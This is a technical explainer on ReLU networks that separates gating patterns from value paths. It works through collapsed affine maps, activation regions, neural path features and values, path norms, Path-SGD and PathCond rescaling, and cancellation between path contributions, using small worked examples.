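# Separating gating patterns from value paths in ReLU networks

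## How a ReLU unit combines a gate and a value

A feed-forward neural network is a function built from layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds the products and passes on one number. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each unit passes on its sum unchanged if the sum is positive and passes on zero if it is negative. The sum therefore determines both whether anything passes (the gate) and how much (the value). Separating gating patterns from value paths means treating these as two objects and asking how much of what a trained network has learned lies in each.

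ReLU is the simplest case. Its algebra is exact, and most of the theory starts with it. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks now rarely use ReLU and instead use smooth relatives such as GELU and SiLU, which shrink negative sums rather than setting them to zero.

### One unit

A ReLU unit has a weight vector $w$, with one weight per input, and a constant $b$, called the bias. For an input vector $x$, its pre-activation is $q = w \cdot x + b$, and its output is the larger of $q$ and 0. For example, a unit with weights (2, −1) and bias −1 has a pre-activation of 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4 for the input (3, 1), so its output is 4. For the input (1, 2), the pre-activation is 2·1 − 1·2 − 1 = −1, so the output is 0.

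The same rule can take the form of a product, which is where Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, begin:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q) = q \cdot \mathbf{1}[q > 0].$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[q>0]$ is the gate, which equals 1 when the pre-activation $q$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The other factor, $q$, is the value. For the input (3, 1) the unit computes 4 × 1, and for (1, 2) it computes −1 × 0. When $q$ is zero, the product is zero whatever the gate, so the gate's setting there is a convention, usually 0.

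A ReLU unit computes both its gate and its value from one weight vector. In *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) wrote that this vector "plays two roles". They doubted that this arrangement has a strong theoretical justification, and thought the case for it was essentially that ReLU networks work well in practice. They then studied units with a separate weight vector for each role.

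The gate and the value are tightly coupled. In the example, the gate switches along the line $2x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and the value grows in proportion to the distance from that line. Tripling the weights and the bias triples every output without changing any gate, but rotating the weight vector changes both the line and the value. Once the line and its active side are fixed, only the steepness can vary. No single ReLU unit can output $x_1$ whenever $x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, because the gate would have to depend on $x_2$ and the value on $x_1$. The coupling also makes the output continuous, with a kink at the line but no jump, because the value is zero exactly where the gate switches.

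The distinction between gate and value also matters for training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight according to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The gate is constant on either side of the line where it switches, so it contributes no slope. The slope comes entirely through the value, and the gate changes only because it depends on the same weights.

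### A whole network with its gates held fixed

Now stack the units. Collect the weights of layer $l$ in a matrix $W_l$, one row per unit, and its biases in a vector $b_l$. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input. Each hidden layer then computes

$$q_l = W_l h_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad h_l = D_l(x)\, q_l .$$

Here $D_l(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with the gates of layer $l$ on its diagonal. Multiplying by it keeps the entries of the units that are on and sets the rest to zero. After $L$ hidden layers, the output layer computes $f(x) = W_{L+1} h_L + b_{L+1}$ with no ReLU.

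The gating pattern of an input is the list of all the hidden-layer gates for that input. It is also called the activation pattern or, with −1 in place of 0, the sign code. The pattern varies between inputs, while the weights stay the same. Lakshminarayanan and Singh describe the units that are on, with the weights that run through them, as the active sub-network for that input, and only this sub-network contributes to the output.

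Suppose that the gates of one input are known and stay frozen. Every $D_l$ is then a constant matrix, no nonlinearity is left, and the layers multiply out:

$$f(x) = Mx + c, \qquad M = W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots D_1 W_1,$$

$$c = b_{L+1} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_{L+1} D_L W_L \cdots W_{l+1} D_l\, b_l .$$

This is the collapsed affine map ("affine" means linear plus a constant). Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, derive it by writing the network in nested form with the diagonal matrices included. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for the output of any hidden layer, including the offset. In the sum for $c$, each bias enters at its own layer and then passes through the later weights and gates, as a signal would. The bias of a unit that is off contributes nothing to the sum.

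A network with two inputs and four hidden units is small enough to check by hand. In the first hidden layer, unit A is the unit from before, with weights (2, −1) and bias −1, and unit B has weights (−1, 1) and no bias. In the second hidden layer, unit C has pre-activation A + 3B + 3 and unit D has pre-activation −A + 2B + 1, where A and B are the outputs of those units. The network's output is 2C + 5D.

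For the input (3, 1), A outputs 4 and B is off because its pre-activation is −2. C therefore outputs 7, D is off at −3, and the network outputs 14. With gates 1, 0, 1, 0, the matrix product gives $M$ = (4, −2). A's bias contributes −1 × 1 × 2 = −2 to the offset and C's bias contributes 3 × 2 = 6, so the offset is 4. The collapsed map returns 4·3 − 2·1 + 4 = 14, which matches the network's output.

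| Input | Gates of A, B, C, D | $M$ | $c$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (4, −2) | 4 | 14 |
| (4, 2) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | (4, −2) | 4 | 16 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | (−16, 16) | 11 | 27 |

All three rows use the same weights. Two of the inputs have the same gating pattern and therefore the same map. The input (1, 2) has a different pattern, and its map has the opposite signs.

### Activation regions

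The collapsed map is exact for every input with the same gating pattern as the input that supplied the gates. The set of these inputs is an activation region. In the example, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 requires A and C to be on and B and D to be off. These four requirements reduce to two conditions on the input, $2x_1 - x_2 \ge 2$ and $x_2 \le x_1$. The network computes $4x_1 - 2x_2 + 4$ everywhere in the wedge they define.

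Linear inequalities also define the activation regions of deeper networks. Once the gates of the earlier layers are fixed, each pre-activation in the next layer is an affine function of the input, so each further gate adds one linear inequality. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) use this argument in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* to show that activation regions are convex, meaning that the straight segment between two inputs with the same pattern stays in the region. Their networks have no biases, so the offset is zero and every region is a cone, because multiplying an input by a positive number changes no gate.

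An activation region differs from a linear region, which is a connected piece of input space on which the network computes one affine function. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, criticize much of the literature for conflating the two. If every unit in some layer is off, the output is constant whatever the other gates do, and many activation regions merge into one linear region. Linear regions also need not be convex. Hanin and Rolnick show that, for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions, so the two counts are close. The pattern and the weights together determine the affine map, but different patterns can give the same map. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses this fact to group regions that have the same matrix $M$, ignoring their offsets.

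Sixty units allow $2^{60}$ gating patterns, but a network produces only a small fraction of them. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions in two-dimensional slices of input space as networks trained on images of handwritten digits. The count started near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for sixty units, and changed little during training.

Inside a region, $M$ is also the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Loukas and colleagues use its length to measure how sensitive the network is there. In the wedge above, the length of (4, −2) is about 4.5, so a step of length one inside the wedge changes the output by at most about 4.5. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) treats a deep network as an affine operator that depends on the input, and notes that its linear part equals the ordinary gradient for ReLU but not for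 SiLU or GELU. The gradient has an extra term for SiLU and GELU because their gates vary smoothly with the input, whereas a ReLU gate is constant within a region.

### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

To compare two inputs by their gates, we need a measure of similarity, and the standard one is a kernel. A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, $k(x,x') = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed rule for turning an input into a vector. (The inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) If $\Phi$ leaves the input unchanged, the kernel is the ordinary inner product $x \cdot x'$. The table of kernel values for all pairs in a dataset is called the Gram matrix. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) illustrates the use of a kernel with a simple classifier that averages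 the feature vectors in each of two classes and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Multiplied out, this rule compares the new input's average similarity to the members of each class, plus a constant. The rule uses only kernel values, so one can run it without computing the feature vectors, which may have infinitely many entries.

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, applies this idea to training. Its feature vector for an input is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights and biases $\theta$, so $K(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x), \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle$. When gradient descent takes a small step to reduce the squared error on $x'$, the output at $x$ changes in proportion to the error at $x'$ times $K(x,x')$. The kernel therefore measures how much training on one input affects the output at another. For a single ReLU unit, the gradient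 is the gate times the input for the weights and the gate alone for the bias, so the kernel is the product of the two gates times $(x \cdot x' + 1)$. For unit A this gives 15 for the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 2), and 0 for (3, 1) and (1, 2), since A is off for (1, 2). Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, it tends to a fixed limit and stays there throughout training. Training the network then amounts to a kernel method with a known kernel. Their proof assumes a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU, though they remark that this assumption does not seem strictly necessary. In a network of finite width, the kernel starts out random and changes as the weights change.

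### What the collapsed map mixes together

In the formula for $M$, the gates and the weights appear separately and can be varied independently. Finkel and colleagues use this to hold a set of patterns fixed while the weights range over all possible values, including weights under which some of those patterns would never occur. In a working ReLU network, the weights and the input determine the pattern, and each input yields a matrix in which the gates and weights are already multiplied together. The entry 4 in the example is the product 2 × 1 × 2 of the three weights on the route from the first input coordinate through A and C to the output. Its value depends on those weights, and also on A and C being on while B and D are off. Routes through B or D would add other products to the same entry, as they do for the input (1, 2), where it becomes −16.

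The collapsed map gives the exact output for every input in its region, and it also gives the gradient. But it combines the values of the weights with the pattern of which weights were switched on, so it doesn't show the two separately.

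## Writing the output as a sum over active paths

Multiplying out a network's matrices merges its gates and weights into the collapsed map. To keep the gates and weights separate, we can expand the product and leave its terms unsummed. Each term belongs to one path, a route from one input coordinate to the output through one unit in each hidden layer.

### Expanding the nested sums

Take a network with two hidden layers, one output and no biases. Let $W_l[k,j]$ be the weight from unit $j$ of layer $l-1$ to unit $k$ of layer $l$, and let $g_{l,k}(x)$ be the gate of unit $k$ in layer $l$ for the input $x$. The output is a weighted sum of what the second hidden layer passes on. Each of those numbers is a gate times a weighted sum over the first hidden layer, and each number there is a gate times a weighted sum of the input coordinates:

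$$f(x) = \sum_k W_3[k]\, g_{2,k}(x) \sum_j W_2[k,j]\, g_{1,j}(x) \sum_i W_1[j,i]\, x_i .$$

For a given input, every gate is just the number 0 or 1. The distributive law therefore lets us move all the factors inside the innermost sum and sort them by kind:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j,k} \; x_i \;\cdot\; g_{1,j}(x)\, g_{2,k}(x) \;\cdot\; W_1[j,i]\, W_2[k,j]\, W_3[k] .$$

Each choice of $i$, $j$ and $k$ specifies one path. The path's term in the sum is the input coordinate where it starts, times the product of the gates along it, times the product of the weights along it. Another hidden layer adds one index to the sum and one gate and one weight to each term, so the same steps work at any depth.

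Lakshminarayanan and Singh gave names to the parts. The activity $\alpha_p(x)$ of a path $p$ is the product of its gates, which is 1 if all of them are on and 0 if any is off. The neural path feature is the vector $\phi(x)$ with one entry per path, $\phi_p(x) = x_{i(p)}\,\alpha_p(x)$, where $i(p)$ is the coordinate where the path starts. The neural path value is the vector $v$ whose entry $v_p$ is the product of the weights along the path. In these terms the expansion is an inner product:

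$$f(x) = \sum_p \phi_p(x)\, v_p = \langle \phi(x), v \rangle .$$

A network with several outputs has one such sum for each output, taken over the paths that end at that output. *GLAI* (2025) states the theorem in this form.

The input and the gates appear only in $\phi(x)$, and $v$ is the same for every input. But the two vectors are not independent in a ReLU network, because the weights that make up $v$ also determine the gates in $\phi(x)$. The formula is therefore linear in the path values only while the gates stay fixed. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) restates a known result that, for a finite set of inputs and almost any setting of the weights, all the outputs are a fixed linear function of the path values in some neighbourhood of that setting, though a gate may switch outside it.

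### Eight paths and three inputs

A small network shows every term. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \quad y = a + b .$$

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. All the weights are 1 or −1, so every path value is 1 or −1. For example, the path from $x_2$ through $h_2$ and $a$ has the value (−1) × (−1) × 1 = 1.

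We can compute the output for three inputs, A = (2, 1), B = (0.5, 1) and C = (2, −3). (These letters named units in the earlier example.) For A, the first layer gives $h_1$ = 3 and $h_2$ = 1. The pre-activations of $a$ and $b$ are then 2 and −2, so $a$ is on, $b$ is off and $y$ = 2. For B, $h_1$ = 1.5 and $h_2$ is off because its pre-activation is −0.5. Then $a$ = 1.5 and $b$ is off, so $y$ = 1.5. For C, $h_1$ is off because its pre-activation is −1, and $h_2$ = 5. Then $a$ is off because its pre-activation is −5, and $b$ = 5, so $y$ = 5.

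| Path | Path value | Term for A = (2, 1) | Term for B = (0.5, 1) | Term for C = (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to a$ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | off |
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to b$ | −1 | off | off | off |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to a$ | −1 | −2 | off | off |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to b$ | 1 | off | off | 2 |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | off |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to b$ | −1 | off | off | off |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to a$ | 1 | 1 | off | off |
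| $x_2 \to h_2 \to b$ | −1 | off | off | 3 |
| Sum | | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |

The neural path value, in the order of the table, is (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1) for all three inputs. The neural path feature of A is (2, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), and its inner product with the path value is 2 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 2. The first two terms cancel even though both paths are active. B has the feature (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. C has the feature (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, −3), which gives 2 + 3 = 5. The two paths through $h_1$ and $b$ are inactive for all three inputs, but an input such as (2, −1) activates them.

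The number of active paths is the number of inputs times the number of units that are on in each hidden layer, which gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 for A and 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for B and C. The starting coordinate doesn't affect whether a path is active, so paths through the same hidden units are either all active or all inactive. In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) use this to group paths by their sequence of hidden units. They treat each sequence as a simple "expert" that computes a linear function of the input, and the product of gates determines whether that function enters the sum.

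A single path can be active under many gating patterns. The path from $x_1$ through $h_1$ and $a$ is active for both A and B, although the gate of $h_2$ differs between them. The set of inputs that activate a path is therefore a union of activation regions, and it can have a more complicated shape than any one of them. This set can be hard to describe even though it is easy to compute whether the path is active for a given input. For the path above, the set is a wedge where $x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ are both positive. But Lorik and colleagues constructed a small network with one input in which a path is active from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2.5 to 3.5, but not in between. In another of their examples, the region of a path shrinks abruptly from half the plane to a quarter when one parameter changes sign.

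### How many paths there are, and why nobody has to list them

With $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of width $w$, there are $d \cdot w^L$ paths. One of the networks that Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, had four hidden layers of 128 units. Each image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 × 128⁴, or about 210 billion, paths to each output. These paths share only about 150,000 weights. If half the units in each hidden layer are on, one path in sixteen is active, or about 13 billion paths.

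The forward pass, the ordinary layer-by-layer computation, adds up all of these terms without forming each one, because it evaluates the nested form of the sum. For the input A, the output of $h_1$ is 3, which combines 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$. The forward pass multiplies this 3 by the weight from $h_1$ to $a$ once, whereas the expanded sum would multiply the 2 and the 1 separately. This reduction in multiplications compounds with depth. In the MNIST network, the output of one unit in the last hidden layer is a sum over 1.6 billion partial paths, and one multiplication applies the next weight to all of them. The whole pass needs about one multiplication per weight.

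*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a proof for any ReLU network whose connections form no loops. The proof is by induction over the units, ordered so that each comes after the units that feed it. Every path from an input to a given unit is a path to one of the units that feed it, plus one more connection. So if the path formula holds for all the feeding units, multiplying by the weight of that connection and the given unit's gate extends the formula to the given unit. The formula therefore holds for every unit, up to the output.

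The same trick counts paths. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, set every parameter to 1, so that every path product is 1, and run a single forward pass on an input of ones. In the small network above, the first layer then gives 2 and 2, the second gives 4 and 4, and the output is 8. For standard image networks, they found the following:

| Network | Parameters | Paths |
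|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 500 | 2.0 million | 3.8 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 2.2 × 10⁵³ |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 5.9 × 10⁵⁴ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 2.6 × 10¹³⁶ |

ResNet-50 has less than a fifth of VGG-16's parameters but vastly more paths, mainly because it is deeper. Path vectors for networks like these are too large to store, but they are useful for proofs and for quantities that can be summed in a forward pass.

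### Biases, convolution, pooling and skip connections

A bias enters the network at its own unit, so its path starts there. The path's value is the bias times the weights along the path to the output, with the number 1 replacing the input coordinate. The path is active if all its units are on, including the first. The offset of the collapsed map is the sum of the values of the active bias paths. In the previous section's example, the contributions of −2 and 6 to the offset are the values of two such paths.

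Gonon and colleagues let bias paths begin at a hidden unit in this way. Verbockhaven instead treats each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and Lorik and colleagues suggest an extra constant unit in each layer. The output is the same in all three versions. Bias paths are comparatively few, because there is no input coordinate to choose. In the MNIST network, biases would add about 270 million paths to the 210 billion.

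Most image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image. Many paths therefore differ only in position and have identical values. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2021) collects such paths into bundles. It analyses a one-dimensional network whose convolutions wrap around at the edges, followed by an average over all positions. Each bundle has one path from every input position and a single path value, and its feature is the sum of the features of its paths. Gonon and colleagues instead treat a convolution as an ordinary layer whose weight matrix has repeated entries, which gives more coordinates but the same sum.

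Pooling layers combine several numbers into one. Max pooling passes on the largest, so it works like a gate on connections. Gonon and colleagues count a path through it as active only if the path comes from the largest number, and they break ties by a fixed order. Average pooling over $n$ numbers multiplies each by $1/n$ whatever the input. Gonon and colleagues treat this factor as a weight, which makes it part of the path value, while Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) treat it as a mask, which makes it part of the feature. Either choice is correct because the factor never changes, so the line between gates and values is partly a convention once a network contains more than ReLU units.

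Skip connections carry a signal around a block of layers and add it back afterwards, so paths can have different lengths. A shortcut that leaves the signal unchanged contributes a factor of 1 to the path product, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) specifies. With $b$ skippable blocks, a path can go through or around each of them, which gives $2^b$ sub-networks. The 2021 paper joins their features end to end into one long vector, and does the same with their values. Its count for fully connected blocks of depth $m$ and width $w$, with two further blocks that every path must cross, is

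$$d \sum_{i=0}^{b} \binom{b}{i}\, w^{(i+2)m - 1},$$

where $i$ is the number of skippable blocks that a path goes through.

Batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each unit's signal, also fits the framework because after training it is an affine layer. Gonon and colleagues name attention as the main standard component that their framework leaves out.

### Path values and rescaling

Many different sets of weights compute the same function because a ReLU unit's output scales with its weights. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the unit has a bias, that must also be multiplied by 10, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains.

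Rescaling $h_1$ this way in the small network changes its incoming weights to 10 and 10 and its outgoing weights to 0.1 and −0.1. For the input A, $h_1$ now outputs 30 instead of 3, but $a$ still receives 30 × 0.1 − 1 = 2. The value of the path from $x_1$ through $h_1$ and $a$ is 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1, as before. Every path through $h_1$ uses exactly one of its incoming weights and one of its outgoing weights, so the factors cancel, and the remaining paths don't use $h_1$. The gates don't change either, so both vectors in the inner product stay the same.

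Rescaling $h_1$ changes the individual weights. All the weights around $h_1$ had size 1 before the change, and afterwards the incoming ones are a hundred times as large as the outgoing ones. We therefore can't judge how much a weight matters to the function from its size alone, unless something else fixes the scale of each unit.

The path values still don't determine the function completely. For example, the network $f(x) = u \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(vx)$, with one input and one hidden unit, has a single path value, $uv$. With $u = v = 1$, the path value is 1, the gate is open for positive inputs, and the network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. With $u = v = -1$, the path value is again 1, but the gate is open for negative inputs and the network computes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Gonon and colleagues note that the path values and the signs of the weights together determine the function.

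The path values also cannot vary freely. A first-layer weight in the MNIST network lies on about two million paths, and changing it scales all of their values by the same factor. Verbockhaven gives an elementary proof that, for almost any setting of the weights, the number of independent directions in which the path values can vary is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. The logarithm of a path value's size is the sum of the logarithms of the sizes of its weights. Rescaling the weights at a hidden unit shifts those logarithms without changing any of the sums, which gives one such shift per hidden unit. By the theorem, there are no other independent shifts of this kind.

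The small network's eight path values have only six independent directions, which is its ten weights minus one for each of its four hidden units. If $v_{ij}$ is the value of the path from $x_i$ through $h_1$ and $j$, then $v_{1a}v_{2b} = v_{1b}v_{2a}$, and the same holds for the paths through $h_2$. In the MNIST network, 210 billion path values have only about 149,000 independent directions. So although the output is linear in the path values when the gates are fixed, training a network is not the same as fitting a linear model with one free coefficient per path.

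### From Path-SGD to path-conditioned training

Researchers began using path products in training methods because gradient descent treats rescaled copies of a network differently. Suppose again that a unit's incoming weights are ten times larger and its outgoing weights ten times smaller. The error's gradient with respect to each incoming weight is then ten times smaller, and so is the gradient descent step. Since the weight itself is ten times larger, it changes a hundred times less relative to its size. Each outgoing weight changes a hundred times more relative to its size. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, pointed out that two networks computing the same function can compute very different functions after a single step of gradient descent.

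Their remedy starts from the path norm, a measure of the overall size of the path values:

$$\|v\|_q = \Big( \sum_p |v_p|^q \Big)^{1/q}.$$

The path norm doesn't change under rescaling, because the path values don't. For a plain network, one forward pass can compute it, using the absolute weights raised to the power $q$ and an input of ones. Neyshabur and colleagues also relate it to a more familiar quantity, the largest norm of any unit's incoming weights. If we rescale the units to make this largest norm as small as possible, then raise it to the power of the number of weight layers, we get the path norm. In the small network, every unit, including the output, has incoming weights of length √2. The cube of √2 is √8, which is also the path norm for $q$ = 2, since there are eight path values of size 1. After the tenfold rescaling of $h_1$, the largest length is 10√2, but the path norm is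 still √8.

Path-SGD divides the usual step for each weight by a number that depends on the paths through that weight. For $q$ = 2, that number is the sum, over those paths, of the squared product of the other weights on the path. For the weight from $x_1$ to $h_1$, it is 1 + 1 = 2 before the rescaling and 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 after it. The rescaling divides the slope by 10 and the divisor by 100, so the step grows tenfold, the same factor as the weight. Networks that start as rescaled copies of each other therefore remain so throughout training. The extra computation per batch is roughly that of processing one more example.

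Neyshabur and colleagues tested Path-SGD on networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units and four image datasets. To unbalance a network, they picked 2,000 hidden units at random, with repeats, and rescaled each by ten times a random factor. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad, which adapts its step size, did far worse from the unbalanced start, often too badly to appear on the plots. Path-SGD gave the same curves from both starts, which follows from the mathematics. From balanced starts it often trained faster and sometimes reached clearly lower test error, though ordinary gradient descent generalized slightly better on CIFAR-100. This advantage is empirical, and the networks were small by later standards. *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2016) extended the method to networks that reuse weights.

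Gonon and colleagues used the path norm to bound what a network can do after training, and extended it to networks with biases, pooling and skip connections. For fixed gates, the slope of the output is a sum of active path values, so its size can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of all paths. This gives

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|v\|_1 \, \max_i |x_i - x_i'| .$$

In the small network, the right-hand factor $\|v\|_1$ is 8, while the true constant is 2. The bound is loose because $\|v\|_1$ includes every path, as if all were active, and sums absolute values, so paths with opposite signs don't cancel.

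On a real network, the looseness is enormous. Gonon and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gap between a network's training error and its error on new data, and computed it for ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The sum of absolute path values would have to be about 10 or less for the bound to be informative, but it was about 10³⁰. Repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining reduced the sum to about 10¹⁷ after nineteen rounds, and for the first eleven rounds the smaller networks were more accurate than the full one. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every input activates every path, and they suggest that bounds using the expected activity of paths could be tighter. As it stands, the total size of the path values, with the gates left out, is almost useless for predicting how well this network generalizes.

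Lebeurrier and colleagues returned to training, but rescale the network only once, before the first step. Their method, PathCond, starts from how path values move when gradient descent changes the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the path values with respect to the parameters. For very small steps, the path values follow

$$\dot v = -\,J J^\top \, \nabla_v \ell ,$$

where $\ell$ is the training error as a function of the path values. (The authors call $JJ^\top$ the path kernel. It compares paths, unlike the neural path kernel, which compares inputs.) Rescaling changes $JJ^\top$ but leaves $v$ and the network's function alone. PathCond looks for the rescaling that brings $JJ^\top$ as close as possible to a multiple of the identity matrix, so that the path values move roughly as if gradient descent acted on them directly. The match can only be partial, since the path values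 have far fewer independent directions than entries.

The matrix $JJ^\top$ has one row per path, which makes it too large to write out. Lebeurrier and colleagues instead work with $J^\top J$, which has one row per parameter and the same nonzero eigenvalues, and their final criterion uses only its diagonal. Each diagonal entry is the sum, over the paths through one parameter, of the squared product of the other parameters. Path-SGD divides that parameter's step by this number when $q = 2$. Path-SGD corrects for differences between these numbers at every step, whereas PathCond reduces the differences once, at the start. If the numbers are already equal, PathCond does nothing. Depending on the network, computing the rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one pass through the training data.

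The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Fully connected networks with PathCond needed up to 1.5 times fewer passes through the data to reach 99% training accuracy, with the largest gain at three hidden layers. A convolutional network with PathCond reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 77% for both standard initialization and an earlier rescaling method. The benefit shrank as the learning rate grew. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, and combining PathCond with Adam and similar optimizers, which most large models use, is left to future work. The rescaling also nearly preserved the function of networks with GELU or SiLU units and sped up their training, even though these units lack ReLU's exact rescaling symmetry.

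## What the collapsed affine map hides

Each coefficient in the collapsed affine map is the sum of the values of the active paths from one input coordinate to the output. The sum keeps the total and loses the terms. The eight-path network from the previous section shows what this costs. It computes $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2)$, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-h_1)$ and $y = a+b$. Leaving out boundaries, it has five activation regions, all with an offset of zero:

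| Inputs | Gates of $h_1, h_2, a, b$ | Active paths | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 < x_2 < x_1$, such as A = (2, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 | (0, 2) |
| $-x_1 < x_2 < 0$ | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | (0, −2) |
| $x_2$ above both $x_1$ and $-x_1$, such as B = (0.5, 1) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| $x_2$ below both $x_1$ and $-x_1$, such as C = (2, −3) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| $x_1$ below both $x_2$ and $-x_2$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

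### Cancellation

For A, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 0 because the two active paths from $x_1$, one through $h_1$ and one through $h_2$, have the values +1 and −1. In the last row of the table, the coefficient of $x_1$ is 0 because no path is active. The difference matters when a weight changes. For example, halving the weight from $h_2$ to $a$ raises A's coefficient to 0.5 but leaves the last row's coefficient at 0.

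The collapsed affine map can hide an input's contribution when its paths cancel. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two positive inputs as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. When $i_1$ is larger, its two paths have values +1 and −1 and cancel, so the map gives all the credit to $i_2$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposes a rule that treats positive and negative terms separately and averages over the order in which they enter. In this example, the rule gives each input half of the minimum.

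Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measured cancellation in trained networks. They move the input in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image, and add up the change in the output that comes through each path along the way. In a ReLU network, a path's contribution is its value times the change in its starting coordinate times the fraction of the line on which the path is active. With no biases and a baseline of zero, the gates stay the same along the line, so the contributions are the terms of the path sum. For A these are 2, −2, 1 and 1.

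Liu and colleagues' main example is a first-layer unit in a network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on MNIST digits. The unit is active on images of a 3 but adds almost nothing to the output for that digit, because the positive and negative totals over its 128 × 128 = 16,384 onward paths to that output nearly cancel. Both totals are similar in size to those for the outputs 8 and 9, where the unit has a large net effect. The cancelling parts also have real effects of their own. When Liu and colleagues replaced what the positive paths carry with what they would carry for the black image, the output changed by about the positive total, and doing the same for the negative paths changed it by about the negative total.

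They picked that unit because it was active but had almost no net effect, so it can't show how common cancellation is. To measure that, they split the effect of every first-layer unit into parts, for every pairing of a digit class with an output, and divided the total size of the parts by the size of their sum. The ratio was roughly three times as large when the parts were single paths as when they were the unit's 128 outgoing connections. Three networks trained from different random starts gave nearly the same distribution. Splitting a sum more finely can never reduce the total size of its parts, so only the size of the increase is an empirical finding. Random weights would also give paths of both signs, so the increase doesn't show that training favours cancellation.

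### Influence through gates

The coefficient of $x_1$ at A, which is also the gradient, is 0, so $x_1$ cannot change the output inside A's region. However, $x_1$ helps determine where that region ends, which the coefficient does not show. Suppose we lower $x_1$ from 2 while keeping $x_2$ at 1. The output stays at 2 until $x_1$ reaches 1, because the path through $h_2$ offsets the path through $h_1$. At that point the pre-activation of $h_2$, which is $x_1 - x_2$, reaches zero and $h_2$ turns off. Only the path through $h_1$ is left, so the coefficient of $x_1$ becomes 1, and the output falls to 1.5 at $x_1 = 0.5$.

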